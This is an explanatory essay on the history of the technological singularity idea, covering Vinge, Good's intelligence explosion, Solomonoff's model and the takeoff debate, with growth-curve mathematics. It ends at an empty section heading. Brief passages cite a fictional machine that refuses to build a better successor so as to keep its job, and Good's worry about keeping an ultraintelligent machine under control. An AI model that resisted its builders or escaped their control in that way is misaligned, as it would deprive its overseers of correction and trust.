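# Early thinking about the technological singularity: Vinge's idea and the transhumanist debate over sudden or gradual change

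## What the dispute was about, and the mathematics it uses

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point at which technology produces minds more capable than human ones, and human affairs change beyond recognition. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the idea its best-known form in a short magazine piece of 1983 and an essay of 1993. During the 1990s, a loose circle of futurists who called themselves transhumanists debated it at length. Few of them doubted that machines or enhanced people would outthink the humans of their time, but they disagreed about what would happen then.

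The word "singularity" combined two claims. The first is that nobody living before a certain point can tell what the world will be like after it. The second is that change comes very fast once that point arrives, on some accounts within days. Vinge (1993) made both claims in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He used "Singularity", with a capital S, to mean the creation of greater than human intelligence together with the break in human understanding that he expected to follow.

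Change can be unpredictable without being sudden, or the reverse. A contributor to a futurist email list remarked in a 1998 message headed *Re: The Singularity* that nobody in 1798 could have predicted how 1898 would turn out. Yet there was no week in that century when everything changed. A demolition crew can bring down a tower in ten seconds and know beforehand where the rubble will land.

The two can even conflict. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), pointed out that people who believe in accelerating change often think it follows smooth curves, which they use to date future inventions with some precision. Anyone who does that for the period after superhuman intelligence arrives can't also claim that the period is unpredictable. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings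 of the word in use. Some imply others, and writers conflate many of them. The two that matter most here are the *prediction horizon*, a point in time beyond which nobody can make useful forecasts, and the *intelligence explosion*, the statistician I. J. Good's term for a loop in which intelligent machines design even more intelligent machines.

The phrase "useful forecasts" is also ambiguous. Someone who can't make them may be unable to say which of several possible futures will happen, as is normal for forecasters, or may be unable to imagine the possibilities at all. The 1998 message interpreted Vinge's worry as the second, which is a much stronger claim.

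### Singularities in mathematics and in black holes

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down. The function 1/x has no value at x = 0, and it grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero from above. A function can also break down without going to infinity. The graph of |x|, the size of x without its sign, consists of two straight lines that meet in a corner at x = 0. The function equals 0 there, but its slope jumps from −1 to +1 and has no value at the corner.

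When a function models something real, a singularity in it usually marks where the model stops applying. Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on the mathematics of self-improving AI, takes this view in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Physicists often treat a singularity in their equations as a sign that the equations have left out some behaviour, and Ord suggests reading models of AI progress in the same way. He is not sure that anybody in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. Sandberg also found few people who expected this, and complained that the word "singularity" had led some people to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. Vinge himself described the Singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded", which does not require any quantity to become infinite.

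Black holes supplied the other source of imagery, and they have two features that writers on the subject borrowed without always keeping them apart.

General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, predicts a point of infinite density, called a singularity, at the centre of a black hole. NASA's *Black Hole Anatomy* adds that this prediction may only signal the limits of the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) describes a singularity as a breakdown in spacetime. Roughly, a traveller's path into a singularity ends after a finite time and does not continue on another side.

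The event horizon lies further out. Not even light can escape from inside it, so no one outside can learn what happens there. An outside observer would see a falling astronaut slow down and seem to freeze just above the horizon, but the astronaut would notice nothing unusual while crossing it and could not detect it with any local measurement. Matter at the horizon need not be dense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, water with the mass of a couple of hundred million suns would already lie within its own horizon at ordinary density.

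Vinge wrote in 1983 that the coming transition would be "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reproduces part of the piece in its *Singularity* entry. Later writers mostly used a black hole's horizon for the comparison instead of its centre. Yudkowsky named the unpredictability claim "Event Horizon", and the computer scientist Ed Felten described believers as expecting a "cultural event horizon" in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post on the technology policy blog of Princeton's CITP.

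Comparing the technological singularity to the centre of a black hole suggests rupture and infinite quantities, while comparing it to the horizon suggests only that outsiders cannot see in, which is compatible with a smooth passage for those who cross. Neither comparison fits history perfectly, because people who stay outside a black hole never learn what is in it, whereas people who wait for the future eventually reach it.

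### Four growth curves

Arguments about the speed of technological change are usually about which curve technology follows, and four curves cover nearly all of these arguments. In the equations below, x is the growing quantity, x₀ is its starting value, t is time, k is a positive constant, and dx/dt is the rate at which x increases.

**Exponential growth** is growth at a constant percentage rate. The increase at any moment is proportional to the amount already there:

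dx/dt = kx, which gives x = x₀e^(kt)

The doubling time is fixed, at about 0.69/k. Felten's examples are a bank account that earns 1% a year, which doubles in about 70 years, and an economy that grows at 3%, which doubles in about 23. No date on an exponential curve is special, because the percentage growth rate is the same throughout. The point where the graph appears to bend sharply upwards depends on how the axes are drawn.

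**Hyperbolic growth** does have a special date. Its simplest equation replaces x with x squared:

dx/dt = kx², which gives x = x₀/(1 − kx₀t)

The percentage growth rate is now kx, so it rises in proportion to x, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. At t = 1/(kx₀) the denominator reaches zero and x becomes infinite. Ord sets out the general case, dx/dt = kx^r. Any power r above 1 produces an infinite value at a finite date, r = 1 gives ordinary exponential growth, and a power between 0 and 1 gives growth that is slower than exponential but faster than linear.

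**Double exponential growth** sits between the two. Its percentage rate also rises, and itself grows exponentially, but x stays finite at every date:

dx/dt = kx ln x, which gives x = x₀^(e^(kt)), for x₀ above 1

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which grows very slowly as x increases. A quantity that starts at 2 and squares itself every ten years grows to 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536.

Why does one of these faster-than-exponential curves reach infinity while the other never does? Ord gives a general test. If dx/dt = f(x), then a small step dx upwards takes a time of dx/f(x), and the time needed to climb all the way is the sum of those steps:

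t* = ∫ dx/f(x), from x₀ to infinity

For f(x) = kx² the sum is 1/(kx₀), which is finite, so x reaches infinity on a definite date. For f(x) = kx ln x the sum grows without limit, so x never reaches infinity, even though it grows faster than exponentially. Models that use only powers of x miss this narrow range between exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity in finite time. Showing that progress is faster than exponential is therefore not enough to show that it leads to a singularity in the mathematical sense.

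**An S-curve** looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling K. The standard version is the logistic equation:

dx/dt = kx(K − x)

While x is small, K − x is nearly constant and growth is close to exponential. Absolute growth is fastest at the inflexion point, when x is half of K, and then slows as K − x shrinks. Sandberg argues that knowledge could follow such a curve, because if the universe contains only a finite stock of useful facts, the remaining ones get harder to find. He also argues that physical resources can't sustain exponential growth forever, because even a civilisation spreading at the speed of light reaches a volume of space proportional only to t³. Some writers used "singularity" for the inflexion point, when change is fastest.

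A small worked case shows how differently the curves end. Suppose a quantity doubles every 10 years. After 20 years it has grown fourfold. Now suppose the first doubling takes 10 years, the next 5, the next 2.5, and so on, each taking half the time of the one before. The doublings never run out, but their durations add up to 20:

10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 20

Infinitely many doublings fit into 20 years, so the quantity becomes infinite at year 20. It follows the hyperbola x = 20x₀/(20 − t), and nearly all of the growth comes at the end. One year before that point, the quantity is only 20 times its starting value. It reaches a thousand times its starting value about a week before, and a million times about ten minutes before.

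The table compares the four curves as multiples of the starting value. Each doubles in its first ten years. The S-curve has a ceiling of 8, and the double exponential is the quantity that squares itself every decade.

| Year | S-curve | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 19 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 6.6 | 20 |
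| 20 | 3.5 | 4 | 8 | infinite |
| 30 | 5.2 | 8 | 128 | no value |
| 40 | 6.5 | 16 | 32,768 | no value |

An observer at year 10 who knew only that the quantity had doubled could not tell which column it was following. Even at year 15, the S-curve and the exponential differ by only about 5%, which is less than the error in most measurements of technological progress.

To reach infinity in a finite time, as hyperbolic growth does, doubling times must shrink fast enough that their sum is finite. The double exponential's doubling times also shrink towards zero (10 years, then 5.8, then 4.2, then 3.2), but their sum has no limit. Ord applies this to self-improving machines. If each generation of machine needs some fixed minimum time to build the next, say a month, then only finitely many generations fit into any period, and capability stays finite however large each improvement is. The graph of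 capability can become vertical only if the time per generation falls towards zero.

### Transhumanists and Extropians

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, including ageing and limited intelligence. The Extropians were the transhumanist group around the philosopher Max More and his Extropy Institute. They published a magazine, *Extropy*, which later moved online, and much of the early argument about the Singularity took place on their email list. In November 1998, Alexander Chislenko, one of the participants, posted an announcement to the list that repeated a description of the Singularity as "a black hole in the Extropian worldview".

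The dispute took place in a debate organised by the economist Robin Hanson. He explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations on the subject tended to wander too widely for anyone to examine it properly, so he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea in writing. He invited people from well outside the Extropians, including Good, the physicist Freeman Dyson, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the economist Hal Varian. Thirteen people sent comments, among them More, Sandberg, Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the novelists Gregory Benford and David Brin. Vinge replied to them, and for two weeks that September anyone could join in on the Extropians' mailing list.

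### Hard and soft takeoff

People in these debates called the passage to superhuman intelligence a *takeoff*. A hard takeoff takes hours to months. A soft takeoff takes years to decades, long enough for governments, companies and ordinary people to notice and respond. Vinge had a hard takeoff in mind when he asked what the world would look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the first awakening. Max More expected what he called a surge, a rapid but continuous acceleration that never approaches an infinite rate.

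Takeoff speed is separate from the shape of the curve. An exponential with a doubling time of one day multiplies a quantity a thousandfold in ten days, which is a hard takeoff by any standard, but it has no singularity. A hyperbola that reaches infinity in 200 years takes 100 years to double once and another 50 to double again, so growth would be slow for several generations. The terms also leave the mechanism open. Human engineers might make one very large leap without self-improving machines, and machines might improve themselves slowly.

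A takeoff can also look sudden when progress is steady. Sandberg formalises a sketch by Yudkowsky in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises linearly, as a + bt, from a very low start. People are poor at distinguishing levels of ability far below their own, so for a long time they see almost no progress. Machine intelligence then crosses the fairly narrow range between the least and most able humans, where everyone can see differences, and keeps rising at the same rate.

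## Accelerating progress and the intelligence explosion before Vinge, 1958 to 1985

The word "singularity" entered this subject through an obituary of John von Neumann, a mathematician who did early work on computing and game theory and died in February 1957. His friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote it at the request of the American Mathematical Society. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people lived. These seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity", after which life could not go on in any familiar form.

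Ulam described the conversation in one sentence, after recalling von Neumann's remark that people might one day stop valuing abstract science and turn to entirely different interests. The next paragraph is about von Neumann's sense of humour. Ulam doesn't mention machines in the passage, although von Neumann spent his last years on a theory of automata. Vinge quoted the sentence in 1993, but thought von Neumann was still describing normal progress rather than the creation of superhuman minds.

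Vinge also credited von Neumann with the term itself, but Ulam reported only the topic of a conversation, not who used which words. Ulam may not have considered the phrase carefully, since he described the first draft as "written in haste" in a letter to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer (Ulam, 1957). In mathematics, "essential singularity" is a technical term. The function 1/x grows without limit near its singularity, but a function of complex numbers near an essential singularity comes arbitrarily close to every possible value without settling on any. Read literally, the phrase suggests unpredictability more than runaway growth, but it may have been only a figure of speech.

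### World population and Friday 13 November 2026

In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published a paper in *Science* that projected that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026.

Biologists often modelled populations with an S-curve, which fits fruit flies in a milk bottle quite well. As the bottle fills, the flies compete for food and growth slows. The Illinois group argued that people might behave differently because they can communicate. A larger human population can form a larger coalition against nature, so extra people might make everyone's survival easier. The group therefore let the growth rate per person rise with the number of people, N:

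dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k)

Here a₀ and k are constants. The solution is a hyperbola. To find its constants, the group collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and chose the curve with the smallest squared errors:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

In this formula t is the year. The power 0.99 is so close to 1 that growth is almost proportional to the square of the population. The typical error was about 7%, which is small for data spanning two thousand years. The group gave the date a margin of 5.5 years either way, and calculated that Napoleon could have predicted the date to within 30 years using the population figures of his day.

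For 2000, when 26.87 years were left, the formula gives a population of 6.9 billion (179 billion divided by 26.87^0.99, which is 26.0). For 2020, when 6.87 years were left, it gives 26.6 billion.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions, approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

The forecast did well for more than thirty years. A list of publications kept by Umpleby includes a 1987 piece titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, noted that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway between the paper and its doomsday. Population then quickly fell behind the formula. In the mid-2020s, near the predicted date, it was only a little over 8 billion.

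The formula failed because people chose smaller families as child deaths fell, incomes rose, and schooling and contraception spread. Women had an average of about five children in 1960 and have a little over two now. World population growth peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and has since dropped below 1%, whereas the formula needed 3.7% in 2000 and 14% in 2020. The hyperbola depended on a loop in which more people produced better technology and better technology produced more people, but better technology stopped producing more people. The web page *End of the world in 2026?* instead blames the model's lack of any limit on resources. A finite planet does rule out an infinite population, but shortages did not cause the slowdown.

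The fit was also less decisive than it looked. According to *End of the world in 2026?*, a doomsday around 2100 with k = 1.17 also matches the data reasonably well. The margin of 5.5 years measured only how precisely the data determined the equation's constants, assuming the equation was right.

Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* presented von Foerster as "the latest to cry extinction of the human race". His paper was partly a joke with a policy purpose. He and his co-authors agreed with optimists that technology would keep everyone fed, but concluded that our descendants would be "squeezed to death" instead of starving. They wanted governments to hold population steady by keeping families to an average of just over two children. Average family size has since come close to that, mostly without the control mechanism they had in mind.

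### Good's intelligence explosion

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) proposed a new cause of accelerating progress that was absent from Ulam's anecdote and the population formula: machines that think. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than any human and could design machines better than itself. Those machines could then design even better ones. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

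That proviso is demanding because Good expected people to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, so it would have to be cooperative before they had the instructions. He thought the value of an ultraintelligent machine would be enormous but that "the sign is uncertain", since it might make the human race redundant. Yet he opened the paper by asserting that human survival depended on building one early.

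Good's passage, which Gizmodo has called "a simple and elegant proof", has a gap. The definition and the premise about design support only one step, from the first ultraintelligent machine to a better one. For an explosion, each improvement must make the next at least as easy, and Good never states this. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on an ability scale and designs a successor that scores 110. If improvements get harder, the next might gain only 5 points, the one after that 2.5, and so on. Every machine would design a better one, but none would ever reach 120. Everything Good wrote about design would be true of these machines, yet there would be no explosion. Whether improvements get harder is an empirical question, which participants in the 1998 debate argued about at length.

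Good considered other objections. In one science fiction story, a machine refuses to design a better machine because it doesn't want to lose its job. Good replied that such a machine could still improve itself by acquiring new equipment. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains "by the usual method". Good answered that if anyone could build such a machine, then spending twice as much would probably produce an ultraintelligent one. He offered no calculation for this claim. The claim matters because Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses everybody, so his argument has to explain how to get there from a machine that matches one competent engineer. If doubling the budget is enough, the step could be quick. Good did not estimate how long it, or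 the explosion after it, would take.

Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. He was closer on the design, since he expected a very large artificial neural network, trained partly by reward and punishment and fluent in ordinary language. He also thought that tiny radio transmitters might connect the artificial neurons. He declined to be specific about what would follow. The explosion would transform society "in an unimaginable way", and he asked "who am I to guess" what principles the later machines would use. So in 1965 Good had already combined the claim of runaway improvement with the claim that the future beyond superhuman intelligence is unknowable, though he gave the second claim only a few words.

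### Stent and the end of progress

Gunther Stent, a molecular biologist at Berkeley and author of *The Coming of the Golden Age: A View of the End of Progress* (1969), expected the acceleration to stop. Two Caltech professors, Dickerson and Delbruck, set out his reasoning in a pair of reviews, also titled *The Coming of the Golden Age*. Stent accepted that progress had been speeding up for thousands of years. He thought people formed the idea of progress only about two centuries ago, when change became fast enough to notice within one lifetime. But he thought there had to be an upper limit, and he placed it within a few decades.

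Stent's main argument was psychological. He held that people strive to master the world because they grow up insecure. Their success makes the next generation safer, and children who grow up safe have less of that drive. He concluded that progress undermines itself, and he took the beats and hippies of the 1960s as early evidence. He expected a small minority to keep the technology running while everyone else lived in comfort without much ambition.

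He added that the sciences were running out of room to advance. Chemistry and biology had a finite subject matter and would soon have no deep problems left. Physics had no such limit, but its experiments were becoming too expensive and its aims less clear. Mathematics was open-ended too, but the human brain might not have evolved to handle the mathematics still to come.

Delbruck found the case for a limit persuasive, but Dickerson did not. He complained that Stent gave opposite reasons for the same conclusion, since chemistry and biology were at a dead end because they were finite and physics because it was infinite. His historical objection was stronger. Farming had freed people from the constant search for food, much as industry was doing in 1969, and most of them did not become idle. The surplus supported full-time craftsmen, and eventually cities and writing.

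Later work in Stent's own field soon contradicted him. In the decades after the book, biologists learned to read long stretches of DNA and then to edit genes, and they still have plenty of deep problems to solve. His general idea that success can weaken the process that produced it holds up better. Something similar happened with world population, as prosperity reduced the number of births.

Vinge later used Stent's golden age as his picture of a future in which the Singularity never arrives. He noted that Stent had said the development of transhuman intelligence would be enough to break the forecast. This exception fits Stent's argument, because comfort would not necessarily sap an artificial mind's ambition, and the limits of the human brain would not restrict its mathematics.

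### Solomonoff's infinity point

Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the mathematics of machine learning, supplied equations for the loop that Good had described only in words. His paper, *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985), lists milestones on the way to machines far more capable than the whole community of computer scientists. One is a machine with roughly human problem-solving ability in fields such as mathematics and science. Solomonoff thought the hardest step before that machine was a general theory of problem solving, which might take 1 to 50 years. The equations start once both the theory and the machine exist, when people can buy artificial researchers.

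Let C be the size of the computer science community, humans and machines together, with C = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and let R be the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Solomonoff made two assumptions:

dC/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = AC

In the first equation, the community grows as fast as money can buy computing power. In the second, the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the size of the community. In 1985 the cost of computing halved about every four years, which sets A = (ln 2)/4 = 0.1733. A community twice as large would halve the cost in two years.

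Dividing the first equation by the second removes time and leaves C dC = (R/A) dx. Integrating this from the starting values gives Rx = R + A(C² − 1)/2, and therefore

dC/dt = R + A(C² − 1)/2

The C² term makes the growth hyperbolic. For any positive R, C becomes infinite at a finite date, which Solomonoff called the "infinity point". He gave waiting times of 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01. Direct integration gives values about 0.1 year shorter. Cutting spending from R = 1 to R = 0.01 makes the wait less than five times as long.

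Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to one human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Hardware equal to 10,000 brains, a generous estimate of the size of the community, would then cost $100 billion. If the price halved every four years, it would fall to about $100 million after forty years. Spending $10 million a year from then on corresponds to R = 0.1. On those figures, the model starts in about 2025 and reaches the infinity point in about 2036, provided that the software exists by then.

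Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations fail close to it, and expected only a hundredfold increase in the community of researchers within the 11 years. Even that estimate depends on the least believable part of the curve. With R = 0.1, the community is only about 12 times its original size a year before the infinity point, and it reaches 100 times about six weeks before. By then the cost of computing would have to halve every two weeks, and factories would need to design, build and install new generations of hardware at that pace.

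The second assumption is Good's missing premise in mathematical form. It is that a given number of researchers can achieve the same percentage improvement however far computing has already advanced. If each doubling of x instead halved the percentage improvement they could achieve, the second equation would become dx/dt = AC. The two equations together would then give exponential growth, which does not reach infinity at any date. At R = 0.1 the community would eventually double about every five years. Solomonoff recognised that the continued fall in the cost of computing was the critical part of the model. That fall had so far depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and he admitted that confidence in undiscovered ones was "a faith based on performance of the past".

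A scientific community a hundred times larger, he reasoned, might produce a century's worth of inventions in a single year. He did not think this would make the future harder to foresee, because he expected very intelligent machines, with better models and more computing power, to predict the results of social action far better than anyone had before. But he accepted that greater intelligence might not remove one difficulty. Publishing a forecast can change what people do, and in some cases every forecast that could be published would turn out false.

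## Vinge's claim, 1983 to 1993

Vernor Vinge came to the idea of the Singularity through a story he couldn't write. In March 1966 the magazine *Analog* published his "Bookworm, Run!", about a chimpanzee whose intelligence experimenters raise to the human level. He thought the important story would be a sequel about the first human to get the same treatment. He never wrote it, but he tried something similar, which the editor John W. Campbell rejected in a letter that began "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

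Vinge told the anecdote in his collection *True Names and Other Dangers* (1987), in a passage reproduced on the web page *Vinge's Law*. The practical lesson was to keep superhuman characters offstage, or to show them as children or in disguise. More broadly, he concluded that a forecaster faces the same obstacle as a novelist once the future contains minds better than the forecaster's own. He illustrated this by writing that Mark Twain might have predicted television, but a dog never could.

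A novelist has to supply what the superhuman character thinks and does, while a forecaster may need only the outcome. *Vinge's Law* uses the chess computer Deep Blue as an example. Anyone who could predict each of its moves could play as well as it did by making those moves. But even a poor player can easily predict that Deep Blue will win, because everybody knows that its goal is to win. Campbell's rule is therefore a good reason to expect a superhuman mind's methods to be surprising, but it is a reason to expect surprising results only if nobody knows the mind's goals.

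### From the centre of the black hole to its horizon

Vinge recalled in 2001 that he first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes this account beside part of the 900-word column he published in *Omni* in January 1983. In the column he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own and that the world would then pass "far beyond our understanding". As evidence, he wrote that the prospect already troubled his fellow science fiction writers because it made realistic stories about an interstellar future impossible. To set a story more than a century ahead and keep the world intelligible, he argued, a writer needed a nuclear war in between.

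His novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) avoids the difficulty by skipping the Singularity. The characters were inside "bobbles", devices that isolate people from the passage of time, when everybody else on Earth disappeared. According to Publishers Weekly's review, the main story takes place 50 million years in the future, when about 300 people are left and somebody murders one of their leaders. The survivors also try to work out what happened to everyone else. In *The Singularity*, a chapter from his 1999 book *The Clock of the Long Now*, Stewart Brand summarises their finding that innovations that used to take years were taking months and then days, and then the record stopped.

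One character in the novel objects to calling this "the Extinction". He calls it a Singularity, a place where extrapolation fails and the models that should replace it are "beyond our intelligence", and he concludes that humanity must have moved on to something greater. But a record that speeds up and then stops would look the same if everyone had died. In the novel, human intelligence first increases in about 2200, but Brand reports that Vinge predicted in a 1985 afterword that the real Singularity would come within his readers' lifetimes.

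In 1983 Vinge compared the transition to the centre of a black hole. The essay he gave to a NASA symposium ten years later uses the images of a wall, an edge and an avalanche, and mentions neither the centre of a black hole nor its horizon. The phrase "event horizon" appears in Brand's introduction to a slightly different version, which the *Whole Earth Review* printed that winter as *Technological Singularity* (1993). Brand, who had invited Vinge to contribute, wrote that accelerating technology was already distorting institutions, whether or not people were nearing a metaphorical "event horizon" beyond which everything becomes unrecognisable. He put the phrase in quotation marks, so it may already have been in use.

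Brand developed the image in 1999. He explained the difference between a black hole's singularity and its horizon, and complained that people had begun to treat events a few decades off, "beyond the imagined event horizon", as unknowable rather than just unknown. He also imagined some people riding new technology over the horizon while others lagged behind and lost sight of them. This is a weaker claim than Vinge's, because the future is hidden only from those who fall behind.

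Vinge chose the word "singularity" to convey a loss of understanding. In *Singular Visionary*, an interview for *Wired*, Kelly (1995) introduced a singularity as the point where a function goes infinite. Vinge replied that his own vision was "very narrow". He said that if people ever made machines as smart as humans, they would soon make, or cause to be made, smarter ones, and that would end the human era. He said the name fitted because things were "completely unknowable beyond that point". In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) confirmed that the word need not imply anything infinite.

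### Four routes that share one trend

The 1993 essay opens with four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise. Vinge thought engineers might build computers that were "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks might wake up together with their users. The link between people and computers might become so intimate that users could reasonably be called superhuman. Biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

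Vinge gave the number of routes as one reason for his confidence, and in notes for a talk to an AI conference, Vinge (2010) still counted the breadth of relevant research among the strongest arguments for a Singularity. Having several routes helps only to the extent that they can fail separately. Suppose each of the four has a 30% chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. If they all succeed or fail together, it is still 30%. Vinge's routes were closer to the second case than his list suggests. He wrote in 1993 that the first three depended largely on better computer hardware. In the version of the essay he annotated in 2003, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), he added that the biological route also depended on hardware, though indirectly.

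Hardware had improved along what Vinge called an "amazingly steady curve" for several decades. He concluded, largely from this trend, that someone would create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been promising such things for thirty years, always for a date well in the future. Vinge therefore gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He repeated this range in 2003 and 2010. He gave Kelly a later limit, saying that if his ideas were right, the Singularity would come within 50 years, which would be by 2045.

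Hardware trends can be used to predict when superhuman intelligence will arrive only if one knows how much hardware a mind needs. Vinge reported opinions on this from a workshop that the computer company Thinking Machines held in August 1992. Most participants expected hardware to equal the brain in ten to forty years, between 2002 and 2032, which was very close to Vinge's own window. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally supposed, in which case computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion.

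These estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of ten million, but if computing power keeps doubling every 18 months, they put parity with the brain only 35 years apart. At that rate, a thousandfold increase takes about 15 years and a ten-billionfold increase about 50, so the optimists would have expected parity in 2007 and the pessimists in 2042.

Vinge's forecast was weaker on software, as he partly recognised. He expected software development to involve many false starts and experiments, so that self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. But he had no trend for software comparable to the one for hardware, and no estimate of how long the false starts would last, so his window was a hardware forecast plus an unspecified allowance for everything else.

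### The argument for speed

Vinge argued for a fast transition by comparing how quickly natural selection, humans and machines can solve problems. Animals adapt and sometimes invent, but often no faster than natural selection allows. Selection tests each variation in the real world, so that, in his phrase, "the world acts as its own simulator". Humans can model the world in their heads and imagine the results of different actions, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than selection could. Machines could run such simulations much faster still. Vinge concluded that the coming change would be as radical as the one that separated humans from other animals.

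Vinge then added Good's loop and expected each round to take less time than the last. He loosely called the result "an exponential runaway". He thought it would probably happen faster than any earlier technical revolution, and cited Greg Bear's story "Blood Music", in which the major changes take a matter of hours.

This argument proposes a mechanism, and each step can be tested. Its weak point is the step from faster thinking to faster results. If a ten-year project consists of five years of thinking and five of waiting for experiments, researchers who think a million times faster would finish the thinking in under three minutes, but the project would still take five years. Vinge would presumably reply that good simulations can replace the experiments. That is plausible where people already know the rules, as in mathematics or much of programming, but in other fields someone has to try things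 out in the world to learn what the simulation should contain. His argument therefore works best if making better minds is mostly a matter of calculation.

In his 2003 annotations, Vinge treated the speed of the change as an open question and said a soft takeoff might take more than a century. He thought planning could help in a soft takeoff but would be very difficult in a hard one. He most feared a hard takeoff at the end of an arms race between two states. So the essay's best-known image, of change in the blink of an eye, was one possibility he considered rather than a fixed part of his definition.

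### The opaque wall and the fast-running dog

Vinge again cited his fellow science fiction writers to support the claim that nobody could see past the Singularity. Writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out the consequences of technology in detail, had come to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place incomprehensible beings millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to the unknowable in the near future. Stories about galactic empires had once seemed to belong to a world after humans, and by 1993 even stories about travel between planets did.

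The writers' trouble is evidence of what they believed and of what makes a readable story, but it is not independent evidence of what will happen, because they had put superhuman minds into their futures before the trouble arose. Vinge found ways round the problem in his own fiction. According to *Vinge's Law*, the maximum possible intelligence in his Zones of Thought books falls as a character, even an AI, approaches the centre of the galaxy, which leaves regions for stories that humans can understand.

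His deeper reason rested on a distinction between two kinds of superhuman mind. He used the term *weak superhumanity* for a human-like mind that runs faster. In his example, the mind runs at a million times human speed, so it would live through a year in about 32 seconds. He guessed that it would burn out within a few weeks of outside time. That guess is generous, because three weeks outside would be more than 57,000 years for the mind.

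*Strong superhumanity* means a mind that differs in kind from a human one. Vinge admitted that it was hard to say exactly what this would be like. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of life. At a million times normal speed, those years would take less than nine hours. Most readers will expect the answer to be no. Vinge allowed that the result might be different if the dog's mind were first cleverly rewired.

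The distinction matters because the two parts of the Singularity argument, speed and unknowability, require different kinds of mind. A weakly superhuman mind, which runs human thought faster, is enough for the argument about speed. But a million years of human thought packed into one year would still be human thought, and people could follow at least some of it if they had time to read the results. For the future to be unknowable in principle, there must be an intelligence that is to human intelligence as human intelligence is to a dog's. Vinge said that most speculation relied on the weak kind, and that the best guesses about the world after the Singularity would come from thinking about the strong kind.

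Vinge's only support for such a gap was his comparison with a dog. It shows that speed can't replace every missing ability, but not that humans lack any abilities of that sort, or how large the gap above them might be. When he asked himself what would happen a month or two after the first awakening, he admitted "I have only analogies to point to", and pointed to the rise of humankind. He used animals again when he objected that Good's machine would not be a tool of humanity, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

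Seventeen years later, Vinge still regarded the rise of humans as the most recent precedent, but he had come to think that the Cambrian explosion might be a better one. About half a billion years ago, a great variety of complex animals appeared over some millions of years. This comparison suggests many new kinds of mind living side by side, rather than the single dominant successor suggested by the rise of humans. Vinge asked whether the first to arrive would block the rest, a question that analogies can't settle.

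Vinge still described what existence might be like after the singularity. He expected strongly superhuman beings to communicate at widely varying rates, some far faster than speech or writing. They could copy and merge pieces of themselves, and a self could grow or shrink to fit the problem. He doubted that ordinary ideas of good and evil would apply to them, because those ideas assume separate, fairly stable persons who exchange information slowly. He thought even immortality would be strange, since a mind that never grew would resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years, and one that did grow might end up with little fellow-feeling for the person it had been. He illustrated this to Kelly with a thimble of indigo dye poured into a bathtub, then a swimming pool, and finally the Atlantic. Someone who took "completely unknowable" literally could not say this much, although Vinge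 was describing conditions after the singularity and not predicting events.

### Intelligence amplification

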